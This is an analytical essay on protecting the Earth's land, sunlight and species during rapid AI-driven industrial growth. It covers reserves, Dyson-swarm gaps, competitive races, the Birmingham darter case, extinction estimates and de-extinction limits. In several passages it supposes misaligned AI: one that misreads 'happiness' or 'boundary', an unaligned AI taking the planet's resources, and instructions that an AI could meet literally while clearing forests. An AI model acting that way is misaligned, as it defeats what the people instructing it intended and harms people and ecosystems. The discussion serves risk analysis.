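A reserve is also a form of insurance. If people told an AI to maximise happiness and it filled the universe with smiley faces instead, the Earth would still be there, unless the same failure also led the AI to ignore the boundary, which Baum and Owe acknowledge could happen. An AI that misunderstood "happiness" so badly might well misunderstand "boundary" too, so the insurance would be least reliable in the cases it is meant to cover.

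The binary specifies what the universe is for, while the plan to gather resources first leaves that open. Baum and Owe don't judge whether postponing the question is wise. But people could adopt the reserve now, decide later how to use everything outside it, and shrink the reserve if they changed their minds.

The online post *Sanctuary for Humans* goes further and argues that a reserve would improve the later choice. People who fear being replaced have a strong reason to favour a future full of humans, whatever its merits. If they knew that everyone now alive could keep the Earth or the Solar System, they could think more clearly about the rest of the universe. The reserve would take up perhaps one star system in 10²⁴. However, the sanctuary would be for humans only, so it would remove people's fear for themselves without stopping them from clearing the last forest.

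### A galaxy set aside

Bostrom had suggested a much larger reserve in *Superintelligence* (2014), the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. He imagined an AI that concludes that pleasure is all that matters and converts the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Everyone would probably die, because human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. With the Milky Way spared, a hundred billion galaxies would remain for pleasure, an outcome he called a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)".

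Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objects to judging the choice by the fraction of galaxies it affects. The other galaxies would be the same whichever option Bostrom chose, so they can't affect which is better. Only the Milky Way would differ, and it might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings under one option and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones under the other. Similarly, nobody excuses a murder because billions of other people are still alive. Haggstrom shares Bostrom's wish to keep the galaxy, but doubts that someone who acted on it would be giving morality great weight.

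The objection also applies to a reserve the size of the Earth. Bostrom's earlier figures imply that computers powered by one star could simulate 10²⁵ people at once. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could therefore support about 4.5 quadrillion of them, more than half a million for each person now alive. Someone who simply adds up lives would consider this an enormous loss for the sake of one planet, however large the universe is.

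Fractions matter more when people with different values bargain, or when one person is unsure which values are right. Each set of values can then be satisfied almost completely. Haggstrom's objection is strongest against people who are certain that only total pleasure counts, and they have little need for a later choice anyway.

Bostrom's reserve may be a large sacrifice even as a fraction of the resources people could ever reach. If they can only ever reach the Virgo Supercluster, which has 10¹³ stars, the Milky Way contains at least 1% of the stars within reach. AI systems that had to leave the Milky Way alone would also have to travel for more than two million years to reach another large galaxy. A reserve covering the Solar System would be a far smaller sacrifice, but it would still put the Sun, by far the largest nearby source of energy, off limits.

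### A gap in the collectors

To use most of the Sun's energy, AI systems could surround it with a vast swarm of solar collectors, often called a Dyson sphere, which would need a gap to keep the Earth lit. The Earth is a disc of radius R, about 6,370 km, at a distance d of about 150 million km from the Sun. The fraction of sunlight it intercepts is its area divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

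πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. But a hole in a swarm of solar collectors that let through only this light would have to follow the Earth around the Sun. According to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, such a hole is possible but hard to arrange, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does.

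A permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit wouldn't have to move. Seen from the Sun's centre, a band as wide as the Earth takes up R/d of the shell, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is nearly 100,000 times as much as the hole.

Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as the Earth. People on Earth would see only a thin strip of the Sun through a band that narrow. If the collectors were at Mercury's distance, a band that kept the whole Sun in view all year would take up about 0.7% of the shell. Collectors farther out could catch most of the light that came through this band but missed the Earth's path, so the final loss could be much smaller.

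The table compares these gaps with what people could afford if eight billion of them each owned an equal share of the Sun's output.

| Gap | Share of the shell | People whose shares would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| A moving hole for the light that now reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 |
| A band along the Earth's orbit, treating the Sun as a point | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 340,000 |
| A band at Mercury's distance that keeps the whole Sun in view | 0.7% | 60 million |

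A real swarm would also need careful engineering. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on as they crossed it, or hover on the pressure of sunlight. They would also give off heat. If they captured nearly all the Sun's light and radiated the energy evenly in every direction, the Earth would receive about as much heat from them as it now gets from the Sun, in addition to the sunlight through the gap. They would have to direct most of that heat away from the Earth for as long as the swarm existed.

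Even so, giving up less than 1% of the Sun's output is a small sacrifice to keep a living planet. But four generous people couldn't secure the Earth's sunlight by giving up their own shares, because anyone else could still block it with a solar collector.

### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky points out that the Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77 is of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury goods company. Arnault could give away $77 and hardly notice. He would spend it on something he wanted, but his decision would depend almost entirely on whether he wanted it, rather than on the size of his fortune.

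Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could get their sunlight through trade. According to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. But the law rests on the assumption that the people in both countries continue to exist. It doesn't show that humans could produce more with the Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. When cars replaced horses, the work horses could still do was not always worth the cost of their hay.

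This is a good answer to people who think that an unaligned AI would spare us because the Solar System is large. It applies differently to an AI that follows human instructions, which doesn't need to care about frogs if the people instructing it do. Many people want the Earth to stay alive, and the surveys of willingness to pay suggest that they would give up something for it. The danger is that they never tell their AI systems so, perhaps because each person assumes that someone else has, or that the wish is too obvious to mention.

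An instruction to protect people would not be enough to spare the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI system told to keep everyone alive and otherwise to gather resources could do both while taking nearly all the light that forests and oceans depend on.

### Growth starts here

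At the start of an industrial explosion, every factory and power station is on Earth. *If Anyone Builds It* gives this as a reason why an AI might use up the planet despite the resources elsewhere. The AI could use the oceans to cool its computers and turn rock into probes to send to other stars. Sparing them would slow it down, and the longer it takes, the more galaxies the expansion of the universe carries out of its reach.

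The delay from sparing land depends on how quickly industry can grow in space. Suppose industry doubles every year on land and, once it has filled the permitted land, every five years in space. Closing half of the land to industry moves one doubling into space, which adds four years. Closing 90% moves a little over three doublings and adds about 13 years. If industry grew as fast in space as on land, closing land would cause no delay in either case.

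By Bostrom's arithmetic, a 13-year delay is a very small loss for humanity as a whole, but a party that accepts the delay alone is worse off. If one of two equal rivals closes half of its land and the other closes none, the first will have only about 57% as much as the second once both are growing in space. Most of the loss from sparing the Earth therefore comes from falling behind a rival that doesn't spare it.

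### Falling behind once or every year

Christiano expected people's scruples and short-term wishes to reduce their influence only once. If an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources invests everything, while humans invest only a tenth of their 99%, the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence. He thought a majority might regain some of the lost influence, for example by taxing savings.

But some forms of restraint cost more than a single loss, because they slow growth itself. If two rivals start equal, and the restrained one loses a fraction c at the start and then doubles every T′ months while the other doubles every T months, its size after t months, as a fraction of its rival's, is

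(1 − c) · 2^(t/T′ − t/T)

The table compares the effect of losing 5% once with the effect of doubling every 13 months instead of every 12. The last row is there because the world's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output.

| Years of growth | After losing 5% once | With a doubling time of 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% |
| 10 | 95% | 59% |
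| 20 | 95% | 34% |
| 44 | 95% | 10% |

The two kinds of restraint look the same after one year, so a planner who judged them by early results could badly underestimate the second.

Building a power station in a desert instead of a forest may mean paying once for longer power lines. Collecting seeds before clearing a valley is also a one-off cost. But if every new generation of factories has to wait a month while ecologists survey the sites, a 12-month doubling time becomes 13 months. Spending 5% of output on conservation also slows growth, if growth is proportional to investment. After ten years, a party that did this would have an economy about 71% the size of its unrestrained rival's. A fixed sum each year would soon become a trivial share of output.

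A competitor that wants to protect nature therefore has a reason to draw firm boundaries early instead of weighing every site separately. The drawback is that these boundaries may leave out rare species discovered later.

Restraint reduces humans' share of resources more slowly if they start with a large majority than if they start level with a rival. If humans start with 99% of resources and double them every 13 months, while an unaligned AI doubles its own every 12, humans still hold about 98% after ten years and 90% after 44. With an even split at the start, their share falls to 37% after ten years and 9% after 44.

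### Rivals who want the race

An agreement can remove these disadvantages if all the rivals would prefer to slow down together. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished such races from conflicts in which some competitors do not want to stop.

Two countries might both clear their forests only because each fears that the other will get ahead, and both would gain from a treaty to stop. Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", imaginary agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would think this wasteful, because it could have made the galaxy into paperclips. The locust loses nothing it cares about, so no agreement to stop would make it better off.

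Someone therefore has to keep such agents from arising or growing powerful. Christiano had noted that a large majority doesn't need to copy everything a minority does, because it can forbid some of it. Carlsmith agrees that the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, but finds it frightening. He compares it to Cronus eating his children so that they could not overthrow him. A power strong enough to stop every locust could also become a tyranny or put an end to new ideas.

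A commenter on the talk was less worried and put the chance that defence is easier than attack in space at about 80%. If it is, people could hold on to their own galaxies whatever the locusts did. The estimate is less reassuring about forests, which can't move or harden themselves, and which any party with enough industry nearby could ruin by dimming the Sun or warming the air.

A longer-term worry is that people on Earth will lose the power to protect it once civilisation has spread to other stars. Unlike the rulers of old empires, who could reward distant provinces with trade and punish them with armies, they would have no such hold over settlers hundreds of light years away. The Earth would remain a reserve only if every group of settlers respected it for ever, since a single group that had fallen behind the others could take the planet apart for materials.

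Settlers around another star would have planets of their own, and would lose centuries by coming back to use ours. Within the solar system, asteroids can be mined without destroying forests, and Jupiter has more than 300 times the Earth's mass. The temptation to exploit the Earth is greatest in the first decades, when most industry is still here and a few extra months of growth can decide who leads. People on Earth can also enforce rules most easily then. They will find it much harder to change the goals of AI systems that have already left.

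### Rules for everyone

A law that closes the same places to every competitor can slow all of them without changing who is ahead. If everyone's doubling time rises from 12 months to 13, growth that would have taken ten years takes ten months longer, and each competitor keeps its share. The law has to cover the fastest competitor, and the penalty for breaking it has to exceed the gain.

The same rule can still be harder on some parties than on others. A country with most of the remaining rainforest would give up more land than one that had cleared its forests long ago. If this were a one-time loss, the other countries could compensate it with a single payment. If the reserve slowed the country's growth, they would have to pay it a share of their own growth, because any fixed payment would soon be too small.

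Governments have made an agreement of this kind before. A protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1991, bans mining in Antarctica, where nobody had a profitable mine to give up. A similar agreement on land and sunlight would be easiest to reach before any party had built factories in the protected areas. Governments could monitor land clearing by satellite, and a swarm of solar collectors would be hard to hide. MIRI also sees an international treaty as the way to end competition between AI companies, but its treaty would shut down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

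Even with a treaty, people would have to tell their AI systems exactly what to protect. The table gives some instructions that sound sufficient but leave a lot out.

| Instruction | What an AI system could still do |
|---|---|
| Keep everyone alive | Feed people with a tiny part of the Earth's sunlight and use the rest |
| Preserve every species | Keep a few animals in zoos and the rest as frozen cells |
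| Preserve the Earth | Scan it in detail and use the original for materials |
| Leave the Earth's sunlight alone | Heat the oceans by using them as coolant |
| Build nothing inside the reserve | Divert its rivers or change its climate from outside |

A better instruction would name particular forests, reefs and sacred sites, and set limits on changes to their light, temperature, water and air. It would also apply to any AI systems that the first ones built or hired. People living in these places would still be free to build schools and clinics and to change how they live. The instruction would also specify who could relax the limits, since people may decide after long reflection that they want something else.

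People would also have to say what happens when the instruction conflicts with winning. If an AI system in a close race weighs each forest against its other priorities, it may decide every time that the forest isn't worth a month's delay. A firm prohibition prevents that, but gives an advantage to a rival who ignores the rules. Letting the protection lapse as soon as a rival breaks the agreement could remove that advantage, but each side would then have a reason to accuse the other, and both could lose their forests after a single violation. A penalty that took away some of the violator's factories or collectors in space could restore the balance without anyone clearing a second forest.

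## How much of the Earth rapid growth would take, and how soon

An agreement to protect particular places works only if people know what lives there before construction starts. In Alabama, a local council was due to vote on an enormous data centre only a month after biologists confirmed that a rare fish lived in a creek downstream of the site.

### A fish below the building site

Biologists described the Birmingham darter, a two-inch fish with turquoise fins and red streaks, as a separate species only in 2025. All six known populations live in Valley Creek and its tributaries, in a single county. Marketplace's *Alabama data center could cause rare fish species to go extinct* (2026) reports that driving around the fish's entire habitat takes less than two hours.

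In October 2025 the Yale biologist Thomas Near and his team found the darter in Little Blue Creek, which flows through the site of a planned data centre called Project Marvel. According to Pillion and Hedgepeth, in *A proposed Bessemer data center faces new hurdles*, the team couldn't enter the private site, so they sampled just downstream. The project would have 18 buildings, each the size of a large supermarket. Pillion (2026), in *Trump Administration Stalling Protections for Imperiled Fish Near Massive Alabama Data Center*, gives its size as 1,200 megawatts on 700 acres, or 2.8 square kilometres.

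Construction loosens fine sediment, which can bury the fish or their habitat. Near also fears that warmer water could wipe out the darters in the creek, and that builders may pump out groundwater to stabilise the land. The darter could survive losing one of its six populations, but Near thinks Little Blue Creek is probably one of the few places left where the species can live, WBHM's *The darter fish and the data center* reports. Mining and industry have polluted much of its other habitat, and a limestone quarry has already decimated one population.

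The developers have disputed the danger. Inside Climate News' *Bessemer, Alabama, Could Face Legal Action Over Environmental Impacts* reports that their representative denied any negative effect on the environment. *Fact-Checking Claims About a Proposed Hyperscale Data Center* (Hedgepeth and Isom, 2025) reports that they also said the darter did not live on the site and suggested that residents' concerns came from misinformation. QTS, the company now building the campus, states in *Bessemer, Alabama* that its plan avoids identified wetlands and that its closed-loop cooling will consume no water once it is running. Opponents had expected the campus to use at least two million gallons a day. If QTS is right about the cooling, that removes much of the worry about water use. Sediment from construction would still be a concern, even if the darter lives only downstream, because the sediment will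 flow there.

On 13 November 2025, conservationists petitioned the US Fish and Wildlife Service to protect the darter (Center for Biological Diversity, *Petition Seeks Endangered Species Protection for Imperiled Alabama Fish*, 2025). The agency had 90 days to decide whether protection might be warranted. After a year without an answer, three groups gave notice that they would sue (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Launched to Protect Rare Birmingham Darters*, 2026). On 7 December 2026, 389 days after the petition, the agency announced that protection may be warranted. It must now carry out a full review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Rare Birmingham Darters Move Toward Protection*, 2026).

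Workers have begun excavating rock at the site. A November photograph in *Existentially Threatened by a Data Center* (Hedgepeth, 2026) shows a wide stretch of cleared ground that was nearly all forest less than a year earlier. The darter may still survive. It has lived through a century of coal mining and steelmaking nearby, and Marketplace describes it as thriving for now. But Little Blue Creek was one of the less disturbed parts of its range, so its past survival is only limited evidence that it can survive without that creek.

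### Nevada, Johor and a golf course

Opponents in Nevada acted at an earlier stage of construction. Conservation groups challenged the government's approval of a data centre on public land near Boulder City, arguing that the project threatened wildlife habitat and water. *America's AI Boom Impact on Golf Courses, Green Spaces and Animal Habitats* (Parry, 2026) reports that an appeals panel halted construction in September. The panel found that the Bureau of Land Management had probably been wrong to rely on an environmental review of a different project. In October an appeals board set the approval aside. The bureau must now conduct a separate review, but it could still approve the project (*Data center project proposed on federal land gets sent back*, News From The States, 2026).

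Johor, in southern Malaysia, has more than 70 data centre projects approved or in the pipeline. Two companies are building on a partly cleared hill above a housing estate, and in February about 50 residents camped outside to protest about the dust. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes the protests as the first of their kind in the country. A property company later gave four residents' associations nearly $20,000 for medical costs and household bills. The Star's *Johor won't sacrifice people's wellbeing for data centre investments* (2026) reports that the state's chief minister has promised not to sacrifice people's wellbeing to attract investment. The promise doesn't cover critically endangered primates, which the boom puts at risk of local extinction, according to Resilience's *Malaysia's AI boom is leaving communities and endangered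 wildlife displaced* (2026).

Data centres can also be built on land where there is less to lose. Parry reports that a buyer paid $45.6 million, or $200,000 an acre, for a 228-acre golf course in Pennsylvania as a data centre site. At that price, a different 700 acres for Project Marvel would cost $140 million, about 1% of its $14.5 billion budget. The total cost of moving would be higher, because the new site would also need power lines and a good data connection. Still, the extra cost of moving is the only cost to weigh against sparing the creek.

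### Less than farming, by a long way

Data centres still take up very little of the Earth. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or roughly 50 gigawatts on average. If they were all as compact as Project Marvel, they would cover about 120 square kilometres, twice the area of Manhattan.

The power supply can take far more land than the buildings. A typical solar farm produces roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying 50 gigawatts would take about 5,000 square kilometres.

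| | Data centres | Farming |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 120 km² for buildings, plus 5,000 km² if solar farms supplied all the power | 48 million km² |
| Fresh water each year | 0.1 km³, if all of them used water at the rate Project Marvel's opponents expected | About 2,800 km³ |

The water figure leaves out power stations and chip factories, but even ten times as much water would be tiny compared with what irrigation uses. Data centres also need copper, aluminium and rarer metals. All the world's mines cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, though their roads and the rivers they pollute affect a much larger area.

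In 2019 IPBES, the intergovernmental panel that assesses research on biodiversity, ranked the direct causes of nature's decline. Changes in how people use land and sea came first, mostly because of farming on land, followed by hunting, fishing and logging, then climate change, pollution and invasive species. AI contributes to several of these, but most of the pressure on wildlife would remain even if all work on AI stopped.

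A world total can also hide the damage to a species with a tiny range. Project Marvel's 700 acres are about one 17-millionth of the world's farmland, yet they might contain the headwaters that the darter needs.

### A million species, or fewer than a thousand

The best-known list of species at risk is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature. By its October 2025 update, assessors had evaluated 172,620 species and classified 48,646, about 28%, as threatened with extinction. In 2019, IPBES made a broader estimate that about a million animal and plant species face extinction, many within decades.

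Most of those million species have no scientific name. IPBES started from an estimate of about 8 million species, including 5.5 million insects, and counted roughly a tenth of the insects and a quarter of the others as at risk, which gives about 1.2 million. If only a twentieth of insects are at risk, the total is still 0.9 million, so the conclusion does not depend entirely on the uncertain insect figure.

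IPBES also estimated that species are going extinct tens to hundreds of times faster than they did on average over the past ten million years. For example, about 160 of roughly 11,000 bird species are known to have gone extinct since 1500. Over 525 years, that is about 28 extinctions a year for every million species, while a common estimate of the natural rate is about one.

In *Unpacking the extinction crisis* (2025), Kristen Saban and John Wiens questioned whether people should project such rates into the future. They studied 912 recorded extinctions of plants and animals over the past 500 years. The rate rose for centuries, but in many groups it has fallen over about the last hundred years. Most of the extinctions happened on islands, often after people brought in rats, cats or other invasive species. On continents, most of the lost species lived in fresh water, as the darter does, and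 habitat loss was the main cause. They also found that the groups with the most past extinctions are not always the ones most at risk today.

Part of the recent fall may be an effect of how people keep records. Biologists often wait decades before they declare a species extinct, and nobody has checked on most invertebrates. In 2022 Robert Cowie and colleagues used what is known about land snails to estimate that between 150,000 and 260,000 of the world's two million known species had disappeared since 1500, which is hundreds of times the number of recorded extinctions. The estimate depends on land snails being typical, which is doubtful because so many live on islands. But the darter supports the worry about records, because if someone had destroyed its creeks ten years ago, nobody would have known that a species was missing.

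The Red List and IPBES estimate how many species are in danger, while Saban and Wiens count those that have already gone extinct. Many species can be in danger while few disappear, either because conservation works or because the losses come later. Neither figure is a basis for predicting the effects of an industrial explosion, since farming, hunting and shipping caused most past extinctions.

Ecologists often estimate losses from clearing with the species-area rule:

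S = cA^z

Here S is the number of species, A is the area of habitat, c is a constant that depends on the region, and z is often about 0.25. At that value, halving the habitat eventually removes about 16% of its species, and clearing 90% of it removes about 44%. The rule can overestimate extinctions, and it treats all land as average. Clearing a quarter of a habitat should remove about 7% of its species, but the number could be much lower if builders avoided the places with the most unusual species, and much higher if they didn't.

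### Robots that build robots

All these comparisons describe an economy that doubles over decades. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of what might happen if AI could do all cognitive work and then all physical work.

AI systems would first direct human workers, watching each person through phones or other sensors and advising them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms through better organisation. People who had lost office jobs could move into manual work and double output again. Together, these gains would raise physical production about tenfold.

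Robots would then gradually replace the human workers. A network of mines, factories and machines could build more of the whole network without any single robot having to copy itself. Eventually, very small machines might do much of the building. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies, which have brains and respond to their surroundings, can double their numbers in days, while rats take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use these animals as a guide to how fast machines might multiply at the limits of technology.

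They estimate that the first robot factories would have a doubling time of about a year. In 2022 American manufacturers used physical capital worth about twice the value they added that year, so if all that value were new capital, their stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to between six months and a year.

The other calculation starts from how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, with the skill of the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a rapidly growing robot industry would also have to build its own new factories, which would raise the doubling time to between one and two years. Savings on human managers and engineers could lower it to about a year.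 Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

Growth could then accelerate as people and AI systems learned to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar reviewed how costs had fallen in other industries, and expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. These periods add up to less than six years, however many we include, so within six years the number of robots would be doubling every few days unless something stopped the acceleration.

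### Where the machines might have to wait

Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions than usual. In the main text they estimate an initial doubling time of around a year, but in an appendix they conclude that it is "a few years". The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that their learning curve covers robots but not all other kinds of equipment, any of which could hold back the rest.

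The capital calculation may be too optimistic because robot factories need metal and electricity, and mines and power stations usually require more capital per dollar of output than manufacturers do. Across a rich economy, physical capital is worth about three years of output. If AI systems reinvested everything but worked no better than people, a doubling would take about three years instead of two.

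The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones have argued that essential things that are hard to improve can limit growth, however quickly everything else improves. The welfare formula for nature and produced goods works the same way. If robots and copper mines are poor substitutes for each other, a million extra robots will be of little use without more copper. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss natural resource limits and the case for weekly doubling times. A commenter says tooling and supply chains are the usual bottlenecks in manufacturing.

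People may also slow growth down. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the spread of AI to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly even when a technology works. Davidson and Hadshar accept that people could choose not to automate everything, but expect strong economic and military incentives to automate. They also note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, without robots that could build more of themselves.

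Even slow industrial growth could transform the Earth long before 2500. If industry doubled every six years, it would double about eight times in 50 years, a 300-fold increase.

### One per cent of sunlight

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. World energy use is about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts, while sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at a rate of

1,361 W/m² × πR² ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W,

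where R is the Earth's radius. One per cent of this is about 96 times present energy use. Six doublings multiply energy use by 64 and seven multiply it by 128, so growth would pass 1% after about 6.6 doublings.

We can estimate the warming by assuming that the Earth radiates as much heat as it receives. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so radiating 1% more heat requires a temperature about 0.25% higher. The average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, so this is a rise of roughly 0.7 °C.

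But the Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that arrives and absorbs only 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Waste heat equal to 1% of arriving sunlight is therefore about 1.4% of absorbed sunlight, which would warm the Earth by about 1.0 °C by the same method. The 0.7 °C figure is right for waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight, a level growth would reach slightly earlier, after 6.1 doublings.

Both figures leave out the ways warming causes further warming. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. The waste heat would average 3.4 watts per square metre over the whole Earth. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C. If waste heat has a similar effect, it would cause about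 2.6 °C of warming. The oceans would delay much of this for decades, so people might pass the limit before they noticed the consequences.

The table shows how soon energy use would reach 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, assuming it grows at the same rate as industry. More efficient machines would delay this.

| Growth in energy use | Years to reach 1% | Time until the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
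| 1.5% a year | 307 | 47 years |
| Doubles every six years | 40 | 6 years |
| Doubles every year | 6.6 | 1 year |
| Doubles in a year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every three doublings | 4.6 | 3 months |

In the last row, people who noticed a problem at 1% would have three months before it doubled. Approving a single treaty in that time would be difficult, and the Fish and Wildlife Service took four times as long to make its first decision about one fish.

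### Will land or cool air run out first?

Solar power mostly avoids waste heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway, though panels add some heat where they are darker than the land they cover. But solar panels need a lot of space, while nuclear or fusion reactors need much less and add all of their heat to the planet. The figures in the table are for one source supplying all the world's energy.

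| Source of power | Land needed at 1% of sunlight | Share of all land | Doublings from today until half of all land is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms like today's | 174 million km² | 117% | 5.4 |
| Panels laid edge to edge, 25% efficient | 39 million km² | 26% | 7.5 |
| Reactors, with industry as compact as Project Marvel | 4 million km² | 3% | 10.8 |

With today's solar farms, industry would run out of land before it reached 1%. Even panels laid edge to edge would need more than four times the area of the Sahara, so builders who filled the deserts first would soon want other land. They could also build on the sea, but that would harm the life beneath. With reactors, industry would reach the heat limit after covering only about 3% of the land, an area somewhat larger than India. That figure leaves out mines, roads and homes, but a limit on waste heat could push most further growth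 into space while nearly all the world's land was still free of factories.

The heat limit will not stop anyone by itself, though, because each competitor gains the full output of a new reactor but suffers only part of the warming. Without an agreement, growth could continue until heat damaged the machines, long after it had killed the forests. Preventing this would require rules that cap heat for everyone, such as rules for an Earth reserve. The rules would also need a separate limit on land use, because a cap on heat alone would encourage competitors to switch to solar panels, which take up land.

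Davidson and Hadshar estimate how many robots the Earth could support by supposing that 5% of the sunlight reaching it powers humanoid robots as efficient as human bodies. This would be enough for 100 trillion robots, or about 12,000 per person. Solar panels to supply them would need one and a half times the world's land area, even if laid edge to edge. Reactors could supply the same power on less land, but would warm the Earth by about 6 °C, even without the extra effects of water vapour and melting ice. Davidson and Hadshar used the 100 trillion figure to estimate how fast growth might become, and didn't propose it as a goal. An economy with anywhere near that many robots would leave hardly any room for wild species.

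Whether industry leaves Earth in time also depends on how soon it can grow in space. If energy use on Earth doubles every year and a working space industry takes ten years to set up, energy use would pass the heat limit more than three years before industry could expand into space. During those years, competitors would have to slow down or damage the Earth. Investing early in space industry could therefore save a lot of land, even if building on Earth were cheaper at the time.

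### Surveys before bulldozers

AI could help people find out what a site contains before they build on it. UNDP's *People Centric AI for Conserving Biodiversity* (2025) reports that AI can identify common species in photographs from automatic cameras as accurately as human experts. AI can also classify recordings of animal calls, which helps with nocturnal species and species that are hard to tell apart. Sensors can cover large areas continuously. Much faster analysis could have shortened the 389 days that the darter waited.

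But the species that most need finding are usually rare. There may be few or no pictures of them to train a model on, and a camera in the forest would not have found the darter. Some fieldwork can't go much faster. Many plants are easy to identify only when they flower, and some animals visit a site for only a few weeks a year, so a thorough survey may need all four seasons. If industry doubled every year, it would double during a year-long survey of a single site. Surveyors could avoid that delay by starting now, long before anyone wants the land. They would also need access to private sites and developers willing to publish the results. Pillion and Hedgepeth reported in November 2025 that nobody had publicly released an environmental assessment of Project Marvel.

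AI systems could then compare thousands of possible sites and choose the least harmful ones for a given cost. To protect island species, robots might remove rats and other invasive animals more cheaply than people can.

The largest land savings would probably come from farming. If AI helped farmers or food companies produce the same food on 1% less land, it would free about 480,000 square kilometres, nearly a hundred times the area of solar farms needed to power all of today's data centres. In its early years, AI-driven growth could therefore leave more room for wildlife than there is now, but only if people kept the freed land for wildlife. If the area of solar farms needed for data centres doubled every year, they would need all the freed land within seven years.

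## Whether species and ecosystems can be rebuilt

If solar farms did take the freed land, people might hope to rebuild later what had lived there. At Little Blue Creek, for example, biologists could freeze pieces of fin from a few Birmingham darters before construction, so that someone with better tools could make new darters in 2500. That person would need a readable genome (the fish's complete DNA), a living cell to carry it, an egg, enough genetic variety for a healthy population, the right microbes, anything that young fish learn from older ones, and a suitable creek. Scientists have managed several of these steps in various species, but nobody has yet produced a self-sustaining population of an extinct species.

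### How long DNA lasts

DNA is a long chain of units called bases. After an animal dies, the chain breaks at random places. Long pieces disappear sooner than short ones because they have more places to break. If each link has a chance k of breaking in a given year, the time in which half of all pieces L bases long will break is

half-life = ln 2 / (k · L)

Morten Allentoft and colleagues measured DNA decay in *The half-life of DNA in bone* (2012), using 158 leg bones of moa, the extinct giant birds of New Zealand. At about 13 °C, pieces of 242 bases had a half-life of 521 years. That makes k about 5.5 in a million, so pieces of 30 bases, roughly the shortest that researchers can match to a genome, should have a half-life of about 4,200 years. But age explained only about 39% of the variation in DNA preservation, so the DNA in two bones of the same age can be in very different condition.

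DNA decays faster in warm conditions. The review *DNA storage* gives half-lives, based on Allentoft's work, of 30 years for 500-base pieces at 25 °C and 158,000 years for 30-base pieces at −5 °C. If an animal died today in soil at 25 °C, about half of its 30-base pieces would still be intact in 2500, but only one in 57,000 of its 500-base pieces. *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean* estimates that DNA in Caribbean bones decays about four times as fast as in bones from temperate North America. Plants and insects leave no bones. According to *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*, DNA in dried museum plants decays nearly eight times as fast as in moa bone, and its figures for pinned insects imply a rate about 17 times as fast.

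Preparing a sample properly can prevent nearly all of this decay. DNA sealed in silica might last two million years at −18 °C, and people can keep copying a sequence stored on a computer. Decay is therefore mainly a problem for species that nobody sampled in time.

### The missing 3.44%

The Christmas Island rat died out around 1900. In 2022 Jianqing Lin and colleagues sequenced DNA from two museum skins. The pieces were too short to assemble on their own, so the team matched them to the genome of the brown rat, a close living relative. Almost 5% of that genome had no match, and the gaps were especially common in genes for smell and immunity.

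Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Genomic Limits of De-Extinction*, tried again with the black rat, a better guide, but 3.44% of the genome was still missing. They also simulated undamaged DNA from a living brown rat and matched it to the black rat genome. Even with each base read 110 times on average, only about 96% of the black rat genome had a match. So most of the gap probably comes from differences between the species rather than decay, and some of the "unrecoverable" DNA may still be in the skins, in pieces that nobody can place yet.

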